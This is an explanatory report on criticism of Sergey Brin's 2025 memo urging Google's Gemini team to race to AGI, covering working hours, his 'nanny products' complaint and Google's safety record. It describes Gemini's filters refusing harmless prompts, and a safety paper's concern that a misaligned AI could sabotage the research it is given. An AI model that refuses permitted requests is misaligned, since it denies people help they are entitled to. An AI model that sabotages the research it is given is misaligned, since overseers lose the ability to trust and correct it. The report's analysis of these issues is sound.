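# Criticism of Sergey Brin's statements on the race to artificial general intelligence

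## What Brin said in 2025, and to whom

In February 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to the researchers who build Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. "Competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot," he wrote. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Brin thought Google had what it needed to win, provided the team would "turbocharge" its efforts. Within two days The Verge published the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Critics then objected to his advice to work about 60 hours a week, his complaint that filters had overrun Google's products, and the race itself. In May, according to VentureBeat, he said on stage that Google fully intended Gemini to be "the very first AGI".

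### A founder without a post

Brin held no executive post at Google when he wrote the memo. He and Page had given up their daily duties at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, according to *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025). Brin had been Alphabet's president, and both men stayed on the board.

In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025), Brin says he retired about a month before the pandemic, planning to sit in cafés and read physics books. He saw that this was "not really happening" and started going to the office once Google let people back in. He was franker at Stanford in December 2025. His host recalled that Brin had arrived there as a doctoral student in 1993, according to the transcript from STVP (2025), the university's entrepreneurship programme. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Google cofounder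 Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, quotes him telling the students that in retirement he was "kind of not being sharp", and that staying retired would have been a big mistake.

Ma instead attributes the return to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, and the industry's rush to build rivals to it. Both reasons probably played a part, with Brin drifting back when the offices reopened and getting seriously involved once Google had a competitor to catch. By 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, he was in the office three or four times a week, working with researchers, holding weekly discussions of new AI research and getting involved in some hiring.

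So in February 2025 Brin was a board member and a major shareholder, and on paper he managed nobody. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, the research division that builds Gemini. The Verge thought it remarkable that such a note should come from Brin and not from Hassabis. (Hassabis has since moved. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced in August 2026 that he would become chair and that his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would lead the division.)

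The best evidence of how much weight Brin's 2025 memo carried, given that he held no post, comes from later reporting. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported for Reuters that Brin was using his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources towards work he favoured, and that he had urged hundreds of employees at a town hall that April to move faster. The claim about resources rests on one anonymous source, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's involvement. But it is consistent with a Business Insider report from a month later, relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that Brin's influence over Gemini had grown partly because he could cut through Google's bureaucracy and get teams what they needed. Researchers who received his "I recommend" in 2025 had some reason to treat it as more than a colleague's opinion.

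### The nine points

The memo opens with a few lines of thanks for two years of work on Gemini, followed by the sentence about the race and nine short points. Code comes first because Brin expected AGI to arrive when the AI improves itself. He wrote that it "will happen with takeoff".

In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI does the work that makes the next AI better, so progress may speed up. A model that writes good code lets researchers run more experiments, and they use what they learn to train a better model. That model takes over more of the coding and, in time, some of the research. Each round may be quicker than the last, but it may not be, since experiments need chips and time as well as code. Cai defines the term more narrowly, as the point where the technology can improve without human intervention. Brin was also thinking about the period before that point.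 He expected "a lot of human help" at first, and he ranked coding above everything else because the quality of the code that people and models produce together would determine how quickly they could build the next model. He wanted Gemini to work well on Google's internal code, and he wanted the team to become the most efficient coders and AI scientists in the world by using Google's own AI. According to Cai, recursive self-improvement was among the areas for which Brin was seeking resources eighteen months later.

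Brin's second point was that, in his experience, about 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot of productivity". He said people who worked far more could burn out or lose creativity. Some worked fewer than 60, and a small number did "the bare minimum to get by", which he called unproductive and demoralising for everyone else. He gave no figures to support these claims. Sixty hours is 50% longer than the standard American working week, as Ma noted, and amounts to five twelve-hour days.

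Brin also recommended coming into the office "at least every week day", saying that people communicate far better in person, and he wanted as few reporting lines as possible between countries, cities or even buildings. That last request has larger implications than it appears to, because the division is based in London and its parent company in California. Google required three days a week in the office at the time. According to CoStar News' *Google co-founder says employees should be in office 'at least' every weekday* (2025), the memo had not changed that rule, and a company spokesperson declined to comment on it or on any future change.

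Five of the points are ordinary advice on running an engineering team, and the headlines left them alone:

- On organisation, Brin asked for clear responsibility and for groups in which managers and technical leads share the leadership.
- On simplicity, he told researchers not to train a separate model for a task if a well-written instruction to the existing one would do. He also warned them off needless technical complexity such as LoRA, a cheap way of adapting a model by training a small set of extra weights. The ideal was a single model that people could simply prompt for different uses.
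- Under "excellence" he asked that everything work, down to dashboards and the messages in internal tools.
- Under "speed" he complained of waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Borg, the system that schedules jobs on Google's machines.
- He wanted many small experiments, with the promising ones scaled up to see whether their advantage grew. Teams that work only at large scale, he thought, end up making minor tweaks and chasing test scores, for instance by picking out whichever saved copy of a model happens to do best.

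The ninth point is headed "No punting". In American football, a punt is a kick that gives the ball away, and Brin used the word for an AI product deflecting a request instead of answering it. He wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". Filters are the rules and classifiers that make a product refuse or deflect. He added that the company could not keep building "nanny products" and needed to trust its users. In the point's three sentences, he named no product or filter and gave no example of a request that Gemini should have answered, so a reader cannot tell whether he meant harmless questions that Gemini dodged or protections against serious misuse. The Verge took him to be pushing, or seemingly pushing, to remove Gemini's guardrails.

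None of the nine points is about safety or alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The words "safety", "alignment" and "risk" do not appear in the published text. Brin was telling a team how to work faster, and nobody expects such a note to serve as a safety policy, so the omission alone would prove little. It means more because he also raised two subjects closely tied to safety. He presented AI that improves itself as the way to AGI without saying how people would keep control of it, and he mentioned filters only as a nuisance.

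### A race without an agreed finish

By then, Google had already said publicly that it was pursuing AGI. According to Li's *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'* (2025), Hassabis described the goal in May 2024 as a system with "human-level cognitive capabilities", and the company repeated that it was building towards AGI when it announced Gemini 2.0 that December. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had shown similar urgency, telling employees late in 2024 that the coming year would be critical and that the company had to move faster, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* (2025).

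Brin added the idea of a final contest with a winner. Critics call this race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest that one company or country must win. The competition was real. The Verge printed his memo in a newsletter that also covered that week's releases of GPT-4.5 by OpenAI and a first "hybrid reasoning" model by Anthropic, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was working on its next model. eWeek reported that Alibaba, another Chinese company, had declared AGI a top priority earlier in the month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said at the start of the year that his company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

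The industry has no agreed definition of AGI, as Li observed and Altman's qualification suggests. Ma described it as AI at least as smart as humans, while Hassabis spoke of human-level cognition. Google DeepMind had tried to define it more precisely in November 2023 with a framework that sorts systems into levels. By eWeek's account, the framework classed products such as ChatGPT and Gemini as "emerging" AGI. The next level, "competent" AGI, would put a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults in tasks like coding, and no system had reached it. Two companies could therefore disagree in good faith about whether either of them had achieved AGI. Companies can race, and feel the pressure of competition, without agreeing on the finish, but it becomes harder to say what the winner would have won or when the others could stop.

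### From a team memo to the news

Brin sent the memo to the Gemini team on a Wednesday, Li reported. The New York Times broke the story the next day, 27 February, and The Verge published the text a day later. In between, most reporters worked from the passages the Times had quoted, which shaped what people first argued about. Li and Ma wrote about the race, the hours, the office and the use of AI for coding. CoStar News, which had seen the memo but covers commercial property, wrote mostly about the office. None of the three mentioned filters. The Verge put the "nanny products" line in its headline and said it stood out most, and PYMNTS picked up the line from The Verge.

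Some coverage also made Brin's audience sound larger than it was. The Verge reported that the note went to hundreds of employees in Google DeepMind and that Brin meant it for a small group of AI researchers, not for Google as a whole. The CoStar News headline described his audience as "employees". Futurism went further and warned Alphabet employees that "the squeeze is just getting started", though most of them had not received the note.

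Brin was writing to specialists who knew what LoRA and Borg were, knew which filters annoyed them, and didn't need a paragraph on Google's safety work. He had no reason to weigh his words as a company does in a policy statement, so it would be a mistake to read the memo as one. But the private audience is only a partial excuse, because people often state their priorities more plainly to colleagues than to the public, and these colleagues were building the system. Brin also made much the same claim about the race on stage in May, so the memo's private audience no longer matters for judging criticism of that claim.

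### Who was answering Brin

Much of the criticism cited against the memo is not about it. This report uses *direct response* for a comment that names Brin or one of his statements, and *general argument* for a criticism of racing towards AGI that applies to his words without mentioning him.

Journalists wrote most of the direct responses, including The Verge's commentary and a Futurism article that calls the recipients Brin's "peons". Windows Central noted in its headline the irony that the engineers might be building models that would take their jobs. A few Google employees anonymously pointed out to The Verge that Brin, who was asking for long days, had himself left in 2019. The safety arguments came mainly from researchers writing about AGI racing in general.

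Dates help to distinguish criticism of Brin's statements from criticism of the pursuit of AGI in general. For example, someone who criticised that pursuit in 2023 cannot have been replying to Brin's 2025 memo, even if an article about the memo quotes the criticism.

A general argument, such as that racing leads companies to skimp on testing, is just as strong if it doesn't mention Brin. But someone still has to show that it applies to his words or to Google's conduct. A direct response to Brin avoids this step, though the critic may read too much into a few quoted lines. Futurism, for example, took "at least every weekday" to imply that good employees should also spend a few weekends in the office. Brin's words allow that reading, but the memo doesn't mention weekends.

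## The call for 60-hour weeks

Brin's sentence about hours in the February 2025 memo begins "In my experience about 60 hours a week". Most reports started quoting at the number, which made a rough personal estimate sound like a rule. He also set an upper limit of sorts by warning about burnout, and he harshly criticized only the few who did the bare minimum.

Some critics read Brin's advice as harsher than it was. Burleigh (2025), in *It's not 40 hours*, wrote that Brin had accused everyone working fewer than 60 hours a week of doing the bare minimum. Hartung, in *The 60-hour workweek fallacy*, understood him to want 12-hour days "at minimum". Brin did not, however, give a date on which the effort would end.

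### A recommendation and a rule

Brin's memo advised coming in every weekday, which went beyond Google's three-day rule but did not change it. The company was tightening its policy anyway. Early in 2025, Google told some remote workers to take a buyout if they would not come in three days a week, Fortune reported. In June it ordered many fully remote staff who lived within 50 miles of an office back to a hybrid schedule, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement on Google's Voluntary Exit Packages and RTO Mandates* (2025). By August, Ma wrote, the company was saying that some unnamed teams would have to come in more often.

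Staff may not have been able to ignore Brin's advice safely. Wilkins, in *Google Cofounder Exhorts Employees to Work 60-Hour Weeks to Create AI*, called it a "heavy-handed suggestion", particularly at a company whose critics accused it of unfair performance reviews that led to arbitrary layoffs. This is the best point in a Futurism article that is mostly invective. Employees quoted in KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) said Google still graded staff on something like a bell curve. Under a curve, a researcher who keeps to 45 hours may slip down the ranking because colleagues have moved to 60, even if their own work is as good as before. That is an inference about incentives, and none of the critics showed that managers marked anyone on the Gemini team down for short hours.

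### Three objections from labour

Wilkins found it "a bit rich" to demand such effort from people whose work, if it succeeds, will replace them. Windows Central's *The final race to AGI is afoot* made the same objection and pointed to executives who expected AI to take over coding. Marc Benioff of Salesforce had questioned whether to hire any software engineers in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg had suggested that AI might do the work of mid-level engineers at Meta that year. Both articles responded directly to Brin, but neither quoted the memo's remark that AI would "initially" need a lot of human help to improve itself. That remark supports their objection because it implies less help later.

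This is ironic, but it doesn't show that 60 hours is the wrong number. A researcher may want AGI for other reasons, or may own enough stock to welcome it. The first people to lose work may well be ordinary programmers elsewhere, who weren't sent the memo and have no say in how fast the Gemini team works.

Wilkins also contrasted the demand with Google's more than 13,000 layoffs in recent years and the $26.3 billion profit it had reported the previous October. Google cut 12,000 of those jobs in January 2023, though Wilkins did not show that the layoffs had affected the Gemini team. With that profit, Google could have afforded to hire more researchers instead of asking the existing ones to work longer days. Brin might have answered that experienced researchers are scarce and that a bigger team is harder to coordinate, and his wish for simple reporting lines suggests a concern with coordination.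 But a company also has a financial reason to prefer longer hours, since recruiting and supervising new employees costs money, while salaried employees can work late at almost no extra cost.

The third objection came from employees who reminded The Verge that Brin himself departed in 2019, arguably leaving Google "rudderless" just before the AI boom. The objection concerns his standing to give the advice, and it has since weakened somewhat. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who called Brin "incredibly hands-on" and said he worked hard. Nobody has published his hours, though. Wilkins asked Google for comment and got no reply.

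A founder can also work 60 hours a week on different terms from an employee. Brin chose to come back, can leave again whenever he likes, and as a major shareholder would gain far more than employees would if Gemini wins.

The Alphabet Workers Union does not appear to have responded publicly to the memo, nor does any labour scholar or named Google employee. The union's June 2025 statement responded to buyouts and office mandates announced that day. In July 2026 its president, Parul Koul, told a rally at Google's headquarters that workers decades ago had heard that "long hours and burnout were the cost of doing business", and had organised and won the 40-hour week anyway. She was making a general argument during a campaign about layoffs, and KQED's report of the speech doesn't mention Brin.

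### Is 60 hours the sweet spot?

Brin offered only his own experience, so the claim needs other evidence. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014), the most directly relevant study, reanalysed figures that a British government committee collected in munitions factories during the First World War, mostly in 1916. Its main data cover 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers at one large factory: about 100 women shaping the metal bodies of fuzes, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men and 15 youths. Average hours ran from 24 to 72.5 a week, a much wider range than modern data usually offer. Investigators recorded the hours people actually worked, and the factory counted output carefully because most workers were paid by the piece.

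Output rose in proportion to hours worked, up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Someone who worked 70 hours produced about as much as someone who worked 56.

Whether this counts against Brin depends on what he meant by "productivity". Economists usually mean output per hour, and on that measure the munitions workers' best week was 49 hours. If Brin meant the most work a person can get done in a week, then 60 hours is close to the peak, and his warning about working much longer also fits Pencavel's fitted curve. He probably meant something like total weekly output, since he was trying to win a race and his staff were not paid by the hour. On Pencavel's curve, going from 40 hours to 60 adds 50% to the hours and about 40% to the output, with the last hours adding least.

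Part of the loss in output in the longest weeks came from Sunday work. In weeks without a day of rest, output was about 10% lower for the same number of hours. When Pencavel allowed for this, the peak moved from 63 hours to 68. Brin recommended being in the office every weekday and didn't mention Sundays, so the 68-hour peak, which is more favorable to him, is probably the fairer comparison.

Pencavel conceded that his sample was small enough that it might look "almost anecdotal", and that the study may understate the damage because people who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the figures. In a separate set of 43 women who cut shell forgings, he found no clear point at which extra hours began to yield less, though most of them worked fewer than 49 hours a week. Modern evidence is also mixed. Collewet and Sauermann (2017), as summarised in Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an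 extra hour of output?*, found no threshold at a call centre, where 1% more hours in a day went with about 0.9% more calls. But they studied daily hours, so their findings can't establish what happens to someone at the end of a fifth 12-hour day.

None of these people were doing research. A factory can count the fuzes it makes each week, but a researcher's best idea of the year may take an afternoon, and a badly designed experiment can waste days of computing time. That suggests fatigue could do more harm in AI research than in a factory. But research is varied and some of the hours are spent waiting for jobs to run, so a researcher may be able to work longer before tiring than someone lifting shell casings. Pencavel expected the threshold to differ between kinds of work. His study gives good reason to expect diminishing returns at some point, but much weaker reason to expect them at 49 hours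 for the Gemini team.

How long people keep working long weeks may matter more than the exact number of hours. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) returned to the munitions workers with the hypothesis that a long week leaves too little time to recover and so harms the next week's work. The workplace specialists Burleigh interviewed about Brin's advice made a similar distinction. Jackie Dube, the head of personnel at a software company, accepted extra hours for a big objective but doubted that a team would be at its most productive if the extra hours became permanent. Dan Kaplan, a recruiter of personnel executives, was more sympathetic to long hours and said ambitious young people would not get ahead working 40 hours a week.

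Online reactions were divided in the same way. *Google co-founder says 60-hour workweek the ‘sweet spot’ for productivity* reports that Catherine Eadie, who teaches about mental health at work, called the 60-hour week "burnout waiting to happen". The same article quotes a company executive who thought Brin was "just being honest", because successful people have always worked long hours. Even if that is true, many unsuccessful people have also worked long hours.

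### The cost to health

*Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021), a study for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, estimated that working 55 hours a week or more led to 745,000 deaths in 2016. People who worked those hours had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40 hours, according to the announcement reprinted in RETS's *Long working hours increasing deaths from heart disease and stroke*.

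Brin's figure falls inside that band, but the band has no upper limit. Its estimate combines people working 55 hours with people working 80, so it cannot give the risk at 60. Most of the deaths were among people aged 60 to 79 who had worked such hours from their mid-forties onwards. A healthy 30-year-old researcher has a very low risk, which would still be low after a 35% increase. Well-paid staff with good medical care may also differ from the average person working 55 hours, who in many countries has neither. The estimates are a serious argument against working 60-hour weeks for years, but a weak one against doing so for a few months.

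### Long hours in the AI laboratories

By the end of 2025, a 60-hour week no longer looked extreme for the industry's leading researchers. Olson and Bobrowsky (2025), in *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, reported that top researchers and executives were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week, and that several compared it to war. Josh Batson of Anthropic said the aim was to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, and called the work the most interesting scientific question in the world. People who feel that way may not need a memo asking them to work long hours. Axios reported in *Overwork is so back* (2025) that such hours seemed limited to a small set of sought-after experts, some of them earning seven figures. In 2026, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC about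 weeks-long pushes of more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot.

So Brin was asking for fewer hours than some of Google's competitors were getting, at least from their top employees. That makes him less of an outlier than the early criticism implied, but it doesn't show that the hours are productive, since all the leading companies could be overworking their staff for fear of one another.

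The closest thing to an assessment from Brin's own audience came eighteen months after the memo, when one of the DeepMind engineers who spoke anonymously to Nolan described "pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time" because the team was in a race and felt it had to catch up. The engineer thought that constantly telling people to work such weeks "usually doesn't work that well" and that people do burn out. The hours closely match Brin's number, but the article doesn't present the remarks as a reply to him, and they are one person's account. Google responded that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

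Google's results in those eighteen months don't settle the argument either. Gemini 3 beat its rivals late in 2025, but Gemini 3.5 Pro then missed several release dates. The engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding, which Brin had put first in his memo. Nothing in Nolan's account suggests that longer hours would have fixed that.

Brin seems not to have discussed the subject in public. HR Grapevine's *Google co-founder urges staff to work 60-hour weeks* (2025) said in July that he had "restated" his call, but its quotations come from the February memo. Cai reported that in 2026 Brin was urging key staff to go "all in" on Gemini, but gave no new figure for hours.

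### Tired people and safety mistakes

Critics who answered Brin warned of burnout, poor health and lost productivity. None appears to have argued that exhausted researchers would make mistakes that leave an AI system less safe, though evidence from other jobs supports such an argument. Pencavel cites a study of hospital nurses in which errors were significantly more likely on shifts longer than 12 hours and in weeks longer than 40 hours. In another study, of more than 10,000 American workers, the injury rate was 23% higher among those who worked at least 60 hours a week and 37% higher among those who worked at least 12 hours a day, which is the average for a 60-hour week spread over five days.

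Applying this to Gemini is an untested inference. A nurse's mistake can reach the patient within minutes, whereas a researcher who misreads a safety test, or forgets to switch a check back on after fixing a bug, usually has colleagues and automated tests to catch the error before release. But the colleagues' ability to catch errors depends partly on how tired they are, and Brin was recommending the same hours to the whole team.

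## The complaint about "nanny products" and what it meant for safety

Alex Heath, who published the memo in The Verge, criticized Brin directly and partly on political grounds. He found it "telling" that Brin, who had attended Donald Trump's inauguration with Sundar Pichai, was now "using his power to seemingly push for removing Gemini's guardrails". Heath gave no evidence for this beyond the memo, so he was right to qualify the claim with "seemingly".

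Brin did not say which filters he meant, so he may have wanted only fewer needless refusals. Heath's alarm would be justified if Brin also wanted weaker safeguards against seriously harmful requests, such as for help with a biological weapon.

### How filters stop harmless requests

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, and can also add separate classifiers that estimate how likely each request is to be harmful and block any that score above a threshold. Google (2026) describes its safety filters as an extra layer of protection around the trained model. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones.

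Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a good filter blocks are harmless. In a hypothetical case, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. Brin's complaint is compatible with two ways of reducing the 2,000. Google could raise the threshold for blocking, which would let more dangerous requests through, or build a more accurate classifier, which could reduce the number without letting more dangerous requests through.

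Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones of the same type. It counts answers to harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score, but it gives more weight to refusing harmful ones. The benchmark excludes bias and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, though much of the public argument about Gemini has been about these issues.

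Google's everyday filters are partly separate from its precautions against catastrophe. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which had an earlier version in early 2025, sets out protocols for severe risks from the most capable models. Dropping a canned reply to questions about an election would not change it. But the methods overlap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes refusal training and harm classifiers among Google DeepMind's defences against severe misuse. So an engineer told to cut filters and trust users would need to know which filters the instruction covered.

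### What Brin thought Google had got wrong

The best-known failure of a Gemini safeguard came in February 2024, a year before the memo, when the model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. It said the model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless prompts. At AGI House in San Francisco that March, Brin said the company had "definitely messed up on the image generation", according to Nolan's *Sergey Brin Says Google 'Definitely Messed Up'*. He mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing. Fortune (2024) reported that he said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He added that rival models also gave strange answers when tested deeply enough.

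Those pictures made nobody safer, and Google could remove that kind of caution without exposing anyone to harm. If Brin still had that kind of caution in mind in February 2025, his complaint was mild. But his 2024 diagnosis is slightly at odds with the memo's call for speed, because thorough testing takes time.

Brin also had some support from Zvi Mowshowitz, a safety writer who is critical of racing towards AGI. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025), a long commentary on Google DeepMind's safety paper, Mowshowitz called Google "a bit overzealous with the guardrails" and thought it counted too many actions as harmful. He added that the guardrails would not delay a skilled and determined user for long. He seems to have preferred missing a few more misuses for the time being to blocking so much, with adjustments later. His judgement supports the claim that Gemini refused too much, but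 he was not writing about Brin, and the commentary doesn't show what Brin wanted done about it.

Brin returned to the subject of caution at Stanford in December 2025. He said Google had "messed up" by underinvesting in AI after its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that he thought the company had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it". The risk he described was embarrassment, which again favours the milder reading of the memo. Still, a founder who has concluded that hesitation lost his company its lead may be impatient with the next person who asks for a delay, whatever the reason. No safety researcher seems to have replied publicly to this remark or to the memo's line on filters.

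Google did not remove its filters. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published in the month of the memo, listed "better safety tuning and filters" among the company's ways of reducing risk, and the 2026 edition still included them. This is evidence against the idea that Brin got Gemini's guardrails removed, but Google may have loosened them, since neither description gives a threshold.

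### Takeoff in the memo and in the safety paper

Five weeks after the memo, Google DeepMind published the safety paper by Shah and colleagues. The paper is 145 pages long, so work on it must have begun well before Brin wrote, and it is not a reply to him. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, co-wrote it. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), he also led the division's AGI Safety Council, which makes recommendations on safety measures.

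On self-improvement the researchers partly agreed with Brin. They found it plausible that AI could automate research and set off a "runaway positive feedback loop". Their supporting argument uses a simple growth model in which research effort makes AI software more efficient, while each new idea may make the next one harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in step with efficiency, A, and the model reduces to:

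dA/dt = θc^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Here c is the stock of computing power and θ is a constant. λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, γ is above 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, but if λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

The evidence on which case applies is thin. Shah and colleagues cited an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio of λ to β in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which is weak evidence for a slowdown. In four other areas of software the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic about speed, and holds the number of chips fixed, which makes it too pessimistic. Brin had written that "AGI will happen with takeoff",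 but his colleagues concluded from the evidence only that such an acceleration was plausible.

Brin wanted better code sooner, but the researchers warned that a feedback loop could leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. They concluded that AI would have to speed up safety research as well.

Mowshowitz, who happened to use the same word as Brin, read the paper as "punting" on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He was right about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which the paper openly left to future work. He was half right about self-improvement. The paper covered AI systems that do the same sort of research as people, including the danger that a misaligned system might sabotage that research. It deferred the case of an AI that edits its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It also deferred the question of what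 to do if AI speeds up capabilities much more than safety, which a company counting on takeoff would need to answer fairly early.

The paper justified waiting by assuming "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities would grow without large jumps if computing power, data and research effort grew gradually. Researchers could then see a danger coming and test their defences along the way. Mowshowitz called this assumption "scary as all hell". He expected bigger jumps once feedback loops began, and he thought even smooth progress could have abrupt effects, because a system might suddenly become able to carry out a plan that had been just out of reach. He accepted planning mainly for the smooth case, but he wanted Google to decide in advance who would raise the alarm after a jump and what would happen next.

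A commenter who wrote as one of the paper's authors replied that the jumps Mowshowitz had cited, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, fell well within the paper's definition of continuity. A new release can look like a leap to users when its developers saw steady progress. The commenter added that continuous progress can still be very fast and that the assumption of continuity might be wrong. The paper explicitly places no limit on progress per month or year, which makes continuity less reassuring than it sounds. If AI systems do the research, the research effort could multiply within weeks, and capabilities could rise smoothly with it while the people responsible for safety had hardly any time to respond.

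Mowshowitz's deeper objection was that Google meant to have future AI do its "alignment homework". The paper's lead author, Rohin Shah, posting as rohinmshah, disputed this description of the division's approach. He compared using AI for alignment research to hiring people, since more capable help gets more done but you have to guard against work that only looks good. Nobody would describe his plan for hiring as leaving the work to the people he hired. His reply seems fair for the near term. For superintelligence, however, he and his co-authors expected that automated researchers might already have replaced human ones, with each aligned system helping to align the next. That is close to what Mowshowitz feared.

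One reader of Mowshowitz's post accepted that the researchers were sincere but noticed that such documents never seem to recommend anything drastically at odds with racing ahead. The reader suspected that the company would ignore or amend any safety plan that stood in the way. Another reader answered that official papers can still persuade governments to take these risks seriously. Shah puts more weight on the people doing the work, and told interviewer Rob Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest force in making AI systems safe on a technical level. None of them was discussing Brin, but the first reader's doubt matters more at a company where a co-founder is urging everyone to go faster.

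### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Brin's wording could have affected Google's safety culture, the habits and incentives that determine whether staff slow down or speak up about a risk. An engineer who wants another week of testing finds it harder to argue for one after a founder has mocked the company's "nanny products". No employee has publicly described this happening, so the argument depends on what Google did.

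In March 2025, within weeks of the memo, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April. A later Fortune (2025) article reported that it was six pages long and that one governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, recorded in its timeline that the card did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April, but did not name them in its reports up to June.

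That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, released by PauseAI's British branch, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to honour commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google's defenders could reply that the company had promised to report on its models' capabilities but not to do so on release day, and that it had labelled the March version experimental. PauseAI allowed for some of this in its own analysis, accusing Google of breaking only the spirit of that commitment. But it alleged that Google had violated another commitment outright, because the company would not say whether governments had taken part in the testing, even when reporters asked. TIME then established that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, had not had access before the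 release.

Because the document was late, the public spent three weeks using a model whose safety testing outsiders could not examine. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests, but the missing government access is harder to excuse as slow paperwork.

There is no evidence that Brin had any part in the release date, the model card or the testing, despite the suggestive timing. OpenAI was also late that year with the documentation for its Deep Research model, and pressure across the industry would explain both delays. Brin's memo may have added to that pressure at Google, but nobody has shown that it did.

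### Google's safety record since

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute is an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks, but a panel of seven outside experts did the grading. They gave Google DeepMind a C, unchanged from the previous winter, which placed it third among nine companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Its best mark was a B- for sharing information. It got a D for existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling much more powerful AI, and no company did better than D+ in that category.

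The index also gave sceptics some support. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had weakened or dropped an earlier pledge to pause on its own if its models approached certain danger levels. The Future of Life Institute added that it was unclear which body inside Google could stop a release independently of the executives. That gap would matter at any company, but more so at one where a founder without an executive post can sway decisions.

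In August 2026 Google announced that it would move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some inside the company worried the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Darth Sahara (2026) notes in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that the team's work includes assessing chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The Reuters report carried in Calcalist's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* covers Brin's calls for speed and the wider reorganisation, but it doesn't say that he ordered any safety staff to be moved.

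Other evidence from that autumn favours Google. Legg said that the industry must not let capabilities get ahead of safety measures, and that a proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models was worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Two weeks later Google gave only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shah and colleagues had recommended the same measure for models with dangerous capabilities in April 2025. So Google has followed its published approach at least once when that meant holding back its best product. However, Anthropic had already restricted a leading model of its own that spring, so the decision put Google at less of a disadvantage in the race.

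## The claim that Google must win the race

Brin repeated his claim about the race in public on 20 May 2025, at Google I/O, the company's developer conference. Hassabis was due to speak alone with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, but Brin joined them on stage unannounced. "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI," Brin said, according to VentureBeat. Kantrowitz asked them whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, Hassabis said just after, and Brin accused him of "sandbagging", or setting himself an easy target. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) also reports Hassabis's joke that Brin only had to call for the advance, while Hassabis had to work out how to deliver it.

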